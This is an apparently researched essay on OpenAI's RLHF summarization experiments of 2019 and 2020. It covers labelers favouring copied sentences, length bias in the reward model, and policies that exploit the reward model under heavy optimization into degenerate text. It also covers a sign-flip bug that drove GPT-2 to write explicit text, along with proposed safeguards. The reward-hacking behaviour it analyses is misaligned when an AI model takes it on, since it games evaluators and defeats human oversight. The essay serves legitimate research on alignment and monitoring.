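An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by asking labelers to choose between a sentence copied from a minor part of an article and an accurate paraphrase of the article's main point. Labelers who followed the instructions would pick the paraphrase, and those who relied on the shortcut would pick the copy.

Training provided few such comparisons. The references never appeared among the four options, and the base model's own paraphrases were mostly false. Once the policy copied 97.5 percent of its sentences, only about one in ten sets drawn entirely from it would contain an uncopied summary, by the same simplified calculation. The team kept collecting some sets with two summaries from the policy and two from the base model, but these mostly compared copies with bad paraphrases. The reward model thus had little chance to learn how highly to score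 a good paraphrase.

### How often labelers and authors agreed

During data collection, 5 percent of the sets went to five different labelers each. For two of the four tasks, the authors later took 100 of these sets, all written by the base model, and had two authors label each one. The figures are the probability that two people picked the same text out of four.

| Who agreed | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
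|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

These numbers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the agreement between authors and labelers as 38 percent for sentiment and 46 percent for Reddit, but the appendix gives those figures for agreement between two labelers. The appendix is probably right, because it lists every pairing separately with a margin of error. In both sets of figures, labelers matched the authors much less often than the authors matched each other.

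Even the people who designed the task disagreed on about four sets in ten. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a labeler often has to choose among summaries with different faults, such as inaccuracy, repetition, or the omission of an important point. Honest people weigh these faults differently, which also makes it hard to spot a careless labeler quickly. Over 20 sets, a labeler who agreed with an author 61 percent of the time would match about 12 of the author's picks, and one who agreed 38 percent of the time would match about 8. Both counts would vary by about 2 by chance, so the two labelers could easily look alike.

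The Reddit figures are weak evidence that labelers were applying their own standard. If they had shared the authors' standard and were only less careful, they should have agreed with an author more often than with each other. This was true for sentiment, where they agreed with an author 44 percent of the time and with each other 38 percent. On Reddit, they agreed with an author only 38 percent of the time and with each other 46 percent. That difference is only about one and a half times its margin of error, so it could be due to chance.

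Even if the labelers shared a different standard, these figures don't show that it favored copying. At the base model's copying rate on Reddit, only about 14 of the 100 sets would have contained a copied summary. The team did not measure agreement on news, where the trained model copied most.

### Why quality control missed the problem

Scale AI handled the quality checks. It taught the task to a small number of trusted labelers and had them judge many sets of base-model text. Where several of them agreed on a set, Scale used it as a benchmark item with a known answer. It then mixed these items, unmarked, into its freelancers' work. Scale continually updated an estimate of each freelancer's reliability, used it to decide how often to send them another benchmark item, and removed people who did badly.

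Labeling companies often have workers check one another's work, but Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes the challenge in OpenAI's project as maintaining quality without that step, which the half-hour turnaround ruled out. In a customer case study, *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week*, Scale AI puts the volume at about 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate, 60,000 labels would take 12 hours.

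The benchmark items came from the base model, so at the start of training they looked just like the real work. As the policy changed, its summaries became different from those in the benchmark, and a freelancer could in principle tell which sets were tests. Someone who noticed could have judged the tests carefully and rushed through everything else, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

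Freelancers who used the shortcut of choosing copied text might have passed the tests even without recognizing them as tests. Trusted labelers are most likely to agree when one summary is clearly better than the others, for example when one is an accurate copy and the other three contain errors. A freelancer who selects the copy in such a set without reading anything else gives the right answer. On sets without a copy, the same freelancer has to judge another way, but may do so well enough to pass. The tests could have exposed the shortcut only if they had included copied summaries that were not the best in their set.

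The team had earlier tried numerical ratings from 1 to 10, which workers could also exploit with simple strategies. When most ratings fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a worker could pass the filter without judging each text properly.

The short turnaround made problems harder to correct. By the time Scale identified a worker who labeled poorly, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The team often discovered declines in label quality only after a training run ended, sometimes long after.

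Ziegler and colleagues blame online collection for much of this. Their experiments can't test that diagnosis, because they used the same fast labeling system for the offline runs, having expected online collection to be crucial. They have no run with slow, carefully checked labels to compare. Judged by the labelers themselves, online collection looked better. With 60,000 labels each, the online model beat the offline one on 65 percent of news articles and 64 percent of Reddit posts. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit.)

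### Testing a model with the people who trained it

As in the style tasks, training and the final comparisons used labelers from the same company, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". A bias shared by the labelers would raise both a model's reward during training and its win rate in the final comparisons.

To see why the votes cannot reveal such a bias, suppose that labelers judge a summary y by

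$$h(y) = q(y) + c\,k(y)$$

Here q is the quality the researchers want, k is 1 for a copied summary and 0 for any other, and c is the bonus labelers give for copying. The reward model learns h, the policy learns to increase h, and the final comparison also measures h.

Suppose a copied summary is 1 point worse than the reference in real quality, but labelers give it a 3-point bonus, so they see it as 2 points better. Under the reward model's formula, adapted to two options, each labeler prefers the copied summary with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent. It then wins 96 percent of majority votes among three labelers, which matches the copying model's result against the references on Reddit. The votes would be the same if copied summaries were really 2 points better and labelers gave no bonus. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of the 2-point difference more precise, but would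 not show how much of the difference is due to quality.

To separate quality from bias, someone has to judge the summaries by a different standard. The human-written reference summaries made this possible in 2019, because the researchers could read them and form their own opinion. A comparison with the base model alone would have shown a win rate above 90 percent and looked like a success. The team found the win over human writers "more worrisome".

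### What the authors proposed

The team planned to collect labels in batches in future work, which would give Scale more time to check them before training continued and let researchers examine the reward model before using it. They also wanted to relax the demand for quick answers. Both changes address the delay in finding bad labels, but slower checks would still not catch the shortcut of choosing copied text if the benchmark labels also favored it.

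Ziegler and colleagues also proposed making the task less ambiguous. Instead of asking which summary is best, researchers could ask a labeler to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Two labelers may disagree about which problem matters most but still agree that both problems are real. Answers would therefore be easier to check, and a labeler could no longer finish just by spotting a copied sentence. However, the reward model learned from choices among four texts, and Ziegler and colleagues leave open how it would learn from written criticism.

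"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" does not propose telling labelers to mark down copied text. That rule would have had a drawback in 2019, because GPT-2's paraphrases were so often false. A labeler choosing among one true copy and three false paraphrases would have had no good option under it.

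## The 2020 repeat with closely supervised labelers

In 2020 OpenAI again trained summarizers on human choices. Six of the nine authors had also written the 2019 paper, and the new project started from that paper's diagnosis that the labelers had judged summaries by a different standard than the researchers. If poor labeling had caused the copying, training with closely supervised labelers should produce a model that copies less and writes summaries the researchers consider good. Stiennon and colleagues did get such a model, but they also changed so much else that better labeling can't explain all of the improvement.

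### How the labeling changed

The team switched from online data collection to batched collection, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. They trained the first reward model on about 11,000 comparisons and the fourth and final one on about 65,000.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors who earned an hourly wage. This gave them less reason to hurry than workers paid per label, although new labelers had to reach a minimum speed. Their paid training included comparisons that immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. After training, they could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or on one-on-one video calls. The team fired the lowest performers.

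Labelers first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post. They then read the post, picked the better summary, and recorded how confident they were. Because they couldn't look for copied sentences without the post, the first step made them read each summary for its meaning at least once.

The written criteria also changed to essence (whether a summary captured the main point of the post), clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, in roughly descending order of weight. The 2019 instructions had put more emphasis on leaving out anything that was not in the source. Under the new criteria, a copied sentence was still accurate but could fail on essence. The published excerpt has no rule against copying.

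To monitor quality, the team gave each labeler some comparisons from a shared pool, about 10 to 20 percent of the total, and researchers occasionally did the task themselves. Most batches also included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and the reference summary, so the team could check whether labelers' standards were drifting by tracking how often they preferred one to the other. That rate stayed roughly constant.

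### Agreement with the researchers

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent (±4 points). The difference could easily be due to chance. These figures cover pairs of summaries from one supervised model and exclude cases where either person was indifferent. They aren't directly comparable to the 2019 percentages, because people choosing at random would agree half the time when given two summaries but only a quarter of the time when given four, as in 2019.

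The patterns of agreement can still be compared. On Reddit in 2019, labelers seemed to agree with each other more often than with the researchers, which hinted that they had a standard of their own. In 2020, two labelers agreed on 69 percent of the same kind of pairs, while a labeler and a researcher agreed on 77 percent. When at least three labelers voted, the result matched a researcher's choice 84 percent of the time. This is what one would expect if the labelers applied the researchers' standard and made independent mistakes.

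Agreement was lower on harder comparisons, falling to about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on pairs from a single trained policy. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that agreement averaged 73 percent over the whole training set.

### Results on Reddit posts

The main test was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the reference summary. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human choices won 61 percent of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43 percent of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human choices won about 70 percent of the time.

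Part of that result came from length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. OpenAI reports that the models "converged to the longest allowable length". Controlling for length lowers the larger model's result from 70 to 65 percent. Length also explains about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The 2019 copying model had won 96 percent of its votes against Reddit references, so the new models did worse on this measure. Their lower figure is easier to believe, because labelers and researchers agreed 73 percent of the time on these final comparisons, as often as labelers agreed with each other. The test was also harder, because the team had filtered out many of the bad references.

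Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on human choices beat the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labelers gave the larger model's summaries a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for its supervised counterpart and 23 percent for the references. The gain in coverage fits the new emphasis on essence, because coverage is what copied sentences most often lack. It also fits the extra length, since a longer summary can cover more.

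### How much the new models copied

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by comparing the pairs of neighboring words in the summary with those in the source. They found the longest sequence of pairs that occurs in the same order in both, then divided its length by the number of pairs in the summary. A ten-word summary has nine pairs, so if five of them appear in the source in the same order, the overlap is 56 percent.

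| Word-pair overlap with the source | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| 1.3B model trained on human choices | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B model trained on human choices | 46.0% | 51.2% |

All four models learned to summarize only from Reddit posts. Training on human choices made the smaller model copy somewhat more and the larger one somewhat less, so it did not consistently increase copying. The overlap measure counts scattered fragments, so it is much looser than the 2019 count of whole copied sentences. A summary can overlap by 50 percent without copying any whole sentence.

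The team also checked whether the labelers had the earlier preference for copied text. It took pairs of summaries written by the same model and counted how often people chose the one with more copying, and how often they chose the longer one.

| Author of both summaries | Labelers chose the one that copied more | Labelers chose the longer one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit | 58% | 54% |
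| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit | 56% | 57% |
| 6.7B model trained on human choices, Reddit | 53% | 56% |
| 6.7B supervised model, news | 50% | 62% |

On the first set of pairs, researchers chose the summary with more copying 62 percent of the time, give or take 4 points, so the labelers' 58 percent doesn't suggest that they favored copying more than the researchers did. On news, copying didn't predict the labelers' choices. Labelers who just picked copied text would have produced much higher numbers, although two summaries from one model differ less in copying than a fully copied summary and a paraphrase do.

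### Why labeling cannot take all the credit

Several other things changed between the two projects:

- The models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million.
- The policy started from a supervised model, and the KL penalty kept it close to that model. The 2019 copier had started from the base model.
- The team filtered the Reddit data. It kept posts from selected forums that fit into 512 tokens, and for the supervised training and the evaluations it kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens.
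- Summaries could have at most 48 tokens. The 2019 limit was higher, which left more room for whole sentences.
- Labelers chose between two summaries instead of four, and about 28,000 of the 65,000 training comparisons included a human-written reference. The 2019 reward model had never seen a reference in its training choices.

The supervised start alone could explain much of the drop in copying. The combined model of 2019 also had one, and it copied only 6 percent of its sentences on Reddit even with loosely supervised labelers. Its weakness was accuracy, which larger models probably improved, because a labeler can reward a good paraphrase only if the model can write one.

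Larger reward models also predicted human choices better. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is about three doublings, which would add 5 or 6 points if the trend holds.

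The reference summaries in the training comparisons also gave the reward model thousands of competent paraphrases to learn from. The new pairs might have produced a better reward model even if the labelers had worked just as before.

One finding suggests that label quality is only part of the explanation. When the team left out the workers who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model did not improve. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. But all these labelers had passed the same training, so the result is weak evidence about how the 2019 labels would have affected the model.

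An experiment with the new models and the old labeling method would have separated these causes. Two reviewers raised the same problem in the reviews that NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published with *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). One asked whether the team had tested its claim that offline collection was better than online, and the other wanted the 2019 system included in the experiments. The paper has neither comparison. The team also could not afford a third useful comparison, in which labelers would have spent a similar amount of time writing good summaries for supervised training.

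### Lead-3 on news articles

The strongest evidence that labelers took a shortcut in 2019 was that they preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries. In 2020 the closely supervised labelers had the same preference on news, giving lead-3 an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54.

Lead-3 summaries were about 50 percent longer, at 475 characters on average compared with 314, and longer summaries received higher ratings for coverage. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that every additional 100 characters raised lead-3's rating by 0.34 points. Shortened to the references' length, it would have scored

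$$6.23 - 0.34 \times \frac{475-314}{100} \approx 5.68$$

Length thus accounts for 0.55 of the 0.69-point difference. The copied sentences keep an advantage of 0.14 points, if the relation between length and rating is linear.

The researchers then checked the ratings by hand and generally agreed with the labelers. One published example shows why a careful reader might agree too. A Dutch company had hired pole-dancing robots to attract visitors to an event in London. The reference summary describes what the robots are made of and who created them, but leaves out the company and the event. It received 3 out of 7 overall, while lead-3, which gives the main story, received a 7. The reference may have been written for readers who had already seen the headline.

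The team had even told labelers to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences read, so that the news references, which were originally bullet points, would not be at a disadvantage.

This weakens the 2019 argument for news summaries. Preferring copied opening sentences to the reference summaries isn't evidence that labelers took a shortcut if careful labelers and the researchers share that preference. Some of the 2019 labelers may still have looked only for copying, but they can't be identified from their votes, because on this dataset the shortcut and a careful reading often lead to the same choice.

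Lead-3 also beat the new models on news, by half a point to a point according to a NeurIPS reviewer, who asked whether the models were ineffective there or the dataset was unsuitable for research. Stiennon and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. They had chosen to train on Reddit because copying the opening of a news article works so well, and they write that lead-3's success calls into question the need for sophisticated summarizers on this dataset. Their models' news summaries were also about half as long as those of models trained on the news references. OpenAI reports that, after controlling for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the references, even though it had not been trained on news summaries.

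### Copied openings on Reddit

On Reddit the result went the other way. Labelers gave poor ratings to two simple copying methods, one that used the post's title and one, lead-2, that used its first two sentences. The paper prints overall ratings for three posts:

| Subject of the post | Reference | Title | Lead-2 | 6.7B model trained on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed work schedule | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
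| An uncertain relationship | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| A boyfriend's gaming | 7 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The labelers gave all six copied summaries a perfect 7 for accuracy but still rated most of them badly, because they left out the point of the post. For the third post, lead-2 contains only a greeting and a statement that the couple has been happily dating for a year. It doesn't mention the gaming.

In 2019, labelers had preferred lead-3 to the Reddit references 97 percent of the time. The reversal supports the original diagnosis for this dataset. The opening sentences are usually a bad summary, and the researchers had good reason to object to the labelers' choices. Cleaner references and a shorter baseline explain some of the reversal, but they are unlikely to have turned an almost unanimous preference into poor ratings on their own.

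The reward model favored Reddit reference summaries over copied openings less consistently than the labelers did. Stiennon and colleagues found that the larger version scored the reference above the post's first two sentences (lead-2) 74 percent of the time, but above the first three (lead-3) only 56 percent. The third sentence adds both information and length, and the reward model tended to score longer summaries higher.

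### The reward model's preference for length

To test the reward model, the team asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labelers choose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. (An appendix gives 76.2 and 66.0 percent.) When the edit made a summary longer, the rates were almost identical, at 88.6 percent for people and 89.2 percent for the reward model.

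People thus favored longer text somewhat themselves, or found the longer edits more helpful, and the reward model exaggerated the difference. Training could turn even the labelers' mild preference into a strong one, just as it could with copying in 2019. Suppose the supervised model writes short and long summaries equally often and labelers pick the long one 57 percent of the time. The reward model then learns a score gap of

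$$\ln\frac{0.57}{0.43} \approx 0.28$$

With β at 0.05, the value in both main runs, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long summary by e^(0.28/0.05), or about 280, and would write the long version 99.6 percent of the time. In practice, the 48-token limit kept the damage small. The team had filtered the references by length partly to measure this effect.

In other tests, the reward model was sensitive to meaning. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger version scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. But it scored a post's title higher than the same title printed twice only 58 percent of the time. The smaller version scored reference summaries higher with "What should I do?" added at the end about two times out of three on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not usually ask for advice. Around two thirds of the dataset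 came from forums about relationships, where that question is a natural ending.

### What happened under heavy optimization

Even with better labels, optimizing too strongly against the reward model made the summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties so that the policies could move further from the supervised model. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the references. The summaries improved at first, but as the policies moved further, labelers liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

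The paper includes summaries from a policy 250 nats away from the supervised model it started from. The two main policies stopped at 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Over 48 tokens, 250 nats means the policy makes each token it writes about 180 times more probable, on average, than the supervised model does. At 14 nats, the factor is about 1.3.

One summary describes a man who wants to take up gymnastics at 28 as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. Another uses the same phrase, "stubbornly postponees", for a landlord who has not repaired a fridge. Nearly all the printed summaries end with a misspelled and obscene plea for help, though they still convey roughly what each post is about. Nothing in them resembles the copied sentences of 2019, so removing one shortcut had not prevented the policy from finding others.

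The same thing happened when the team optimized for ROUGE instead, by generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. OpenAI found that the best summaries from the policies trained against the reward model had about the same predicted reward as the top 1 percent of reference summaries.

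## The reversed reward that produced the worst text

In one run on the sentiment task, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy toward the text that labelers were least likely to pick. Ziegler and colleagues trace the bug to a refactor, a rewrite of code that should leave its behavior unchanged.

The instructions told labelers to choose the most positive and happy of four continuations. They also said to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text "as strongly negative" and never to choose it, even if its attitude was positive. A sad continuation could still win if the other three were sadder, so the rule ranked explicit text below even sad text. The bug reversed this ranking, and the policy quickly learned to write only explicit text, no matter how innocent the excerpt was.

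The authors slept through the training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They call the bug remarkable because a reversed reward usually produces gibberish, but this one produced text that was "maximally bad" by the labelers' standard for the task.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The paper describes the incident in one paragraph, which OpenAI's blog post repeats almost word for word. Neither gives a date, a sample of the text or a training curve, and OpenAI never published the faulty code. Neither account says whether labelers were judging the policy's text during the run, but the proposed remedy, letting labelers stop the training, suggests that they were.

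*The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (Writer, 2024) is the script of a popular video retelling by the YouTube channel Rational Animations. It opens with one OpenAI researcher making a typo, and later has that researcher changing the code one night before going home and perhaps deleting a single minus sign. The script acknowledges that OpenAI has not revealed the exact details. OpenAI mentions a refactor, but not a typo, an individual researcher or a deleted character. The script also describes labelers marking the explicit text down all night while the faulty code turned their low ratings into rewards, which could well have happened but is an inference.

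### How two reversals produced fluent text

The correct reward, R, is the reward model's score r minus the KL penalty. Reversing the whole expression gives

$$-R = -r + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The policy is now rewarded both for low scores and for moving away from the base model, and the second reward soon dominates. Training then favors text that the base model would almost never write, and favors concentrating on a few such texts. −R is highest when the policy always writes one string with a low score and a tiny probability under the base model, and such a string is almost certain to be gibberish.

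The controller that adjusts β would make this worse. It raises β when the policy is too far from the base model, which normally pulls the policy back. With the sign reversed, a larger β rewards the policy more for moving away, so the policy moves further and the controller raises β again. At the maximum rate of 2 percent per step, β doubles every 35 steps, and a style run had about 2,000 steps.

Reversing the KL term a second time gives a different objective:

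$$-r - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty works properly again, but the score is still reversed. The policy gets the most reward by writing text that is likely under the base model and that the reward model scores as low as possible. The controller also works properly, because a larger β again pulls the policy back toward the base model.

| Training maximizes | Expected result |
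|---|---|
| r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent text that labelers like |
| r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent text that labelers reject |

The last row matches what OpenAI reported. The paper's wording is ambiguous, since it says that the bug flipped the sign of the reward and "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". If "the reward" meant only r, flipping it alone would already have given fluent bad text, and flipping the penalty as well would have given gibberish, which is the reverse of what the paper describes. The paper's account makes sense if "the reward" means all of R and the bug reversed the KL term inside it once more. This reading fits the result, but it can't be confirmed without the code, and it doesn't explain how one refactor caused both errors.

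The starting point also mattered, because GPT-2 could already write English before the faulty run began and the working penalty preserved that ability. In a 2020 thread on the forum LessWrong, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a commenter who reports having reversed objectives many times says that a system trained from scratch with a reversed objective usually just fails to learn.

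### The minus sign missing from the paper

The paper also contains a sign error, a missing minus sign in its formula for the reward model's loss. A reward model trained to minimize that formula as printed would give some of its highest scores to explicit text, which labelers almost never picked. A policy trained on those scores with a normal KL penalty would write fluent text of the kind labelers reject, which is the same kind of result as the incident.

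This is probably a coincidence. OpenAI locates the fault in the reward and the KL penalty, and does not mention the reward model's training.

Still, the similarity shows how easy it is to get a sign wrong in this method. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward, while most training software minimizes a loss, so programmers have to insert a minus sign. The sign of the KL term also depends on the order in which the two log probabilities are subtracted. The misplaced plus sign in Hugging Face's worked example is a mistake of this kind.

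### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a rare kind of text can come to dominate a model's output. Suppose the base model writes happy text 50 percent of the time, neutral text 49.9 percent and explicit text 0.1 percent. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and −4, and β is 0.5.

In correct training, the best policy multiplies each share by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. After the double reversal, the factor is e^(−r/β). For explicit text that is e⁸, or about 2,981, so the three weights become

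$$0.5\,e^{-2} \approx 0.07, \qquad 0.499\,e^{0} \approx 0.50, \qquad 0.001\,e^{8} \approx 2.98$$

They add up to 3.55, and explicit text makes up 2.98/3.55, or 84 percent.

| Kind of text | Score | Base model | Correct training | Reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 | 50% | 88% | 2% |
| Neutral | 0 | 49.9% | 12% | 14% |
| Explicit | −4 | 0.1% | 1 in 12.5 million | 84% |

Correct training makes explicit text about 12,500 times rarer than it was, and reversed training makes it 840 times more common. The reversed policy's distance from the base model is

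$$0.84\ln\frac{0.84}{0.001} + 0.14\ln\frac{0.14}{0.499} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.5} \approx 5.4 \text{ nats}$$

This is well within the sentiment task's target of 10 nats. If a policy writes only one kind of text, but writes it as the base model would, it is ln(1/p) nats away from the base model, where p is that kind's share of the base model's output. At 10 nats, a policy could therefore produce one kind of text exclusively even if it made up only about one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) of the base model's continuations.

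If the faulty run used the same 10-nat target, the controller would have pushed the policy further from the base model. At 5.4 nats the policy is below the target, so the controller would lower β by 2 percent per step, halving it in about 34 steps. At a β of 0.25, the best policy in the example writes explicit text more than 99.99 percent of the time, which puts it at 6.9 nats. The remaining 3.1 nats would be enough for it to narrow its output to the worst-scoring 4 or 5 percent of the explicit text.

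The same example shows why one fewer reversal would have produced gibberish. Under −R, a policy that writes only explicit text earns 4 points for its score and about 3.5 for its distance of 6.9 nats from the base model. A nonsense string might have a score of 0 and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base model, or about one in 15,000 per token for 24 tokens. A policy that always writes this string is 230 nats from the base model and earns 115 points.

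PPO can only reinforce text that the policy produces, so the speed of the change depends on how often explicit text turned up at the start. At a share of 0.1 percent, a batch of 1,024 continuations would contain about one explicit continuation. At one in 22,000, the first would appear after about 20 batches. Each would stand out, because a reversed score of +4 is four standard deviations above the average for the base model's text. The policy could also reach explicit text gradually, through romantic and then suggestive scenes, if the reward model scored those slightly below average.

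Continuations without a period in the right place received a fixed score of −1. If the bug reversed that score too, the policy could have received +1 just by leaving the period out. OpenAI doesn't mention any such text, and in the example, explicit text with a period would have received a higher reward.

### Explicit text in BookCorpus

The real share of explicit text in the base model's output is unknown, but the model's training data included some from BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published novels from the ebook site Smashwords. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) found that romance was the collection's largest genre, with 26.1 percent of the books, and noted that romance novels often contain explicit scenes. They name one book whose opening pages warn of "explicit sexual content" and restrict it to adults.

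Bandy and Vincent also searched the text for words from a common list of obscenities. Of about 74 million sentences, 984,028 (one in 75) contained at least one listed word. This count is a poor measure of sexual content, because a random sample of those sentences included slurs and mild swearing as well as some pornographic dialogue, and a scene can be explicit without using any listed word. They leave the true extent of sexual content for later research.

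Smashwords hides adult erotica from its public listings unless a visitor turns the filter off. The researchers who collected BookCorpus don't mention the filter, so it's unclear whether they included books from that category.

Very little explicit text would have been enough. BookCorpus was meant to include only books of more than 20,000 words, or about 1,500 sentences at the collection's average of 13 words per sentence. One in 22,000 of its sentences is about 3,400 sentences, so explicit passages adding up to a little more than two books of that minimum length would reach that share.

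The base model's output need not match those proportions. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely and probably makes rare kinds of text even rarer. The share of explicit text also depends on the excerpt, since a bedroom scene may often lead to it while a conversation at a police station almost never does. The 10-nat target was an average over excerpts, so the policy could diverge from the base model by 5 nats on one and 15 on another. In the example, the best reversed policy at β = 0.5 writes mostly explicit text only where its share under the base model is above roughly one in 5,300. At β = 0.2, a share of about one in 960 million is enough. A falling β could therefore explain how the policy came to write explicit text even in response to innocent excerpts.

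Ordinary sampling did produce suggestive text. In one excerpt in the paper, a character says "You didn't come here, wearing that", and a smaller base model, also not trained on human choices, adds "old-fashioned, sexy little dress".

The contents of BookCorpus may also help explain why the policy settled on sexual text rather than other offensive text, even though the instructions banned both in the same sentence. If two kinds of text have the same score, the best policy writes them in the same proportion as the base model does. After training on so much romance, the base model probably wrote sex scenes more often than other offensive text, such as racist abuse.

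### How labelers could have fed the fault

If the run collected labels online, the labelers' work would have made the fault worse. OpenAI does not describe this effect, which is inferred here from how online collection worked.

The first reward model would have known little about explicit text. Among 5,000 sets of four continuations from the base model, a share of 0.1 percent means about 20 explicit texts. As the policy began to write more of them, labelers would have seen more and rejected them, and each retraining would have made the reward model more certain that explicit text deserved a low score. Suppose that every set contains one explicit text, and the reward model at first gives it a 1 percent chance of being picked. The score gap Δ between it and the other texts is then

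$$\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{e^{-\Delta}+3} = 0.01, \qquad \Delta \approx 3.5$$

If further rejections lower that chance to 0.1 percent, the gap grows to 5.8. The reversed objective turns this gap into a reward for explicit text. With β at 0.5, the best policy then multiplies the odds of explicit text by about 110,000, up from about 1,100.

Eventually the policy would produce sets in which all four continuations were explicit. Labelers were told not to choose such text, but they were also supposed to pick one continuation per set. They would presumably have picked the mildest. The reward model would then have learned to distinguish mild text from extreme text, and the reversed objective would have favored the extreme text.

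Online runs also included validation sets, each with two continuations from the base model and two from the policy. Labelers would almost always have picked a continuation from the base model. The team added these labels to the reward model's training data, so the reward model would have regularly trained on comparisons between ordinary and explicit text.

In a normal run, fresh labels correct the reward model when the policy finds text that it scores too high. With the reward reversed, fresh labels would have made the reward model better at identifying bad text, which the policy was learning to produce, so more careful labelers would have made the result worse.

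OpenAI writes that it instructed labelers to give explicit text "very low ratings", but labelers in the published experiments only picked the best of four options. The incident may date from the team's earlier trials with ratings from 1 to 10, or the paper may use "ratings" loosely.

The difference affects how the reward model could have learned that explicit text was the worst. A rating of 1 shows this directly, while a pick shows only that one text beat three others. With picks, the reward model would need many sets to distinguish a rejected explicit text from a rejected dull one. Either method could lead to the reported result, but ratings would probably need fewer examples.

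### Would an Andon cord have helped?

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the outcome by letting any labeler stop the training. In car factories with this system, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord or presses a button. Toyota UK's guide *Andon* describes every worker as free to stop the production line over a threat to quality.

Pulling the cord doesn't usually stop the line at once. In Toyota's own description, covered in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a lamp lights up and a supervisor hurries over while the line keeps moving to a fixed position. If they solve the problem before it gets there, the line doesn't stop. Another Lean Blog post (2026) calls the cord a request for help with a built-in response time, which works only if a team leader is close by and free to come. If the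 line does stop, work resumes only after someone has resolved the problem, according to Toyota's virtual factory tour.

The people at OpenAI who could have responded were asleep, so if pulling a cord had only sent them a message, it might have gone unanswered until morning. The useful part of Toyota's design is that the line stops automatically when nobody solves the problem in time. Labels came back in about 30 minutes, so a labeler could have seen the first explicit texts soon after the policy wrote them. A rule that paused training after another half hour without an answer would have prevented most of that night's training on the reversed reward.

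Online training already paused whenever labels fell behind schedule, so a button that let labelers refuse a set might have halted the run.

Labelers would also have needed a reason to pull the cord. They saw separate sets of text, mixed with benchmark items from the base model. Their instructions for explicit text were to pick something else, so a labeler who followed them might reasonably have assumed that the system was working.

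False alarms would have been another problem, but a manageable one. If 0.1 percent of the base model's texts are explicit, about one set in 250 contains at least one even when nothing is wrong. A cord that stopped training at every report could have interrupted a healthy run of 5,000 labels about 20 times. If training instead paused only when labelers reported five sets out of 100, the normal rate would cause a pause in fewer than one in 10,000 groups of 100 sets, while the faulty policy would have caused one almost immediately.

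The cord helps only with faults that labelers recognize. No labeler would have stopped the summarizers from copying, because labelers preferred the copied summaries.

### Cheaper checks

The simplest precaution is to read some of the output before leaving a run unattended. OpenAI reports that the policy quickly learned to write explicit text, so a few dozen samples from early in the run might have revealed the problem. Saving samples for the next morning would not have affected this run, since nobody was awake to read them.

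OpenAI could have set an automatic alarm on the reward model's average score. Because the scores have mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's text, the average over a batch of 1,024 continuations starts near 0, with a standard error of about 0.03. A drop to −0.2 would be more than six standard errors, and in the worked example the reversed policy's average score is −3.3. The alarm could have stopped training after several low batches in a row.

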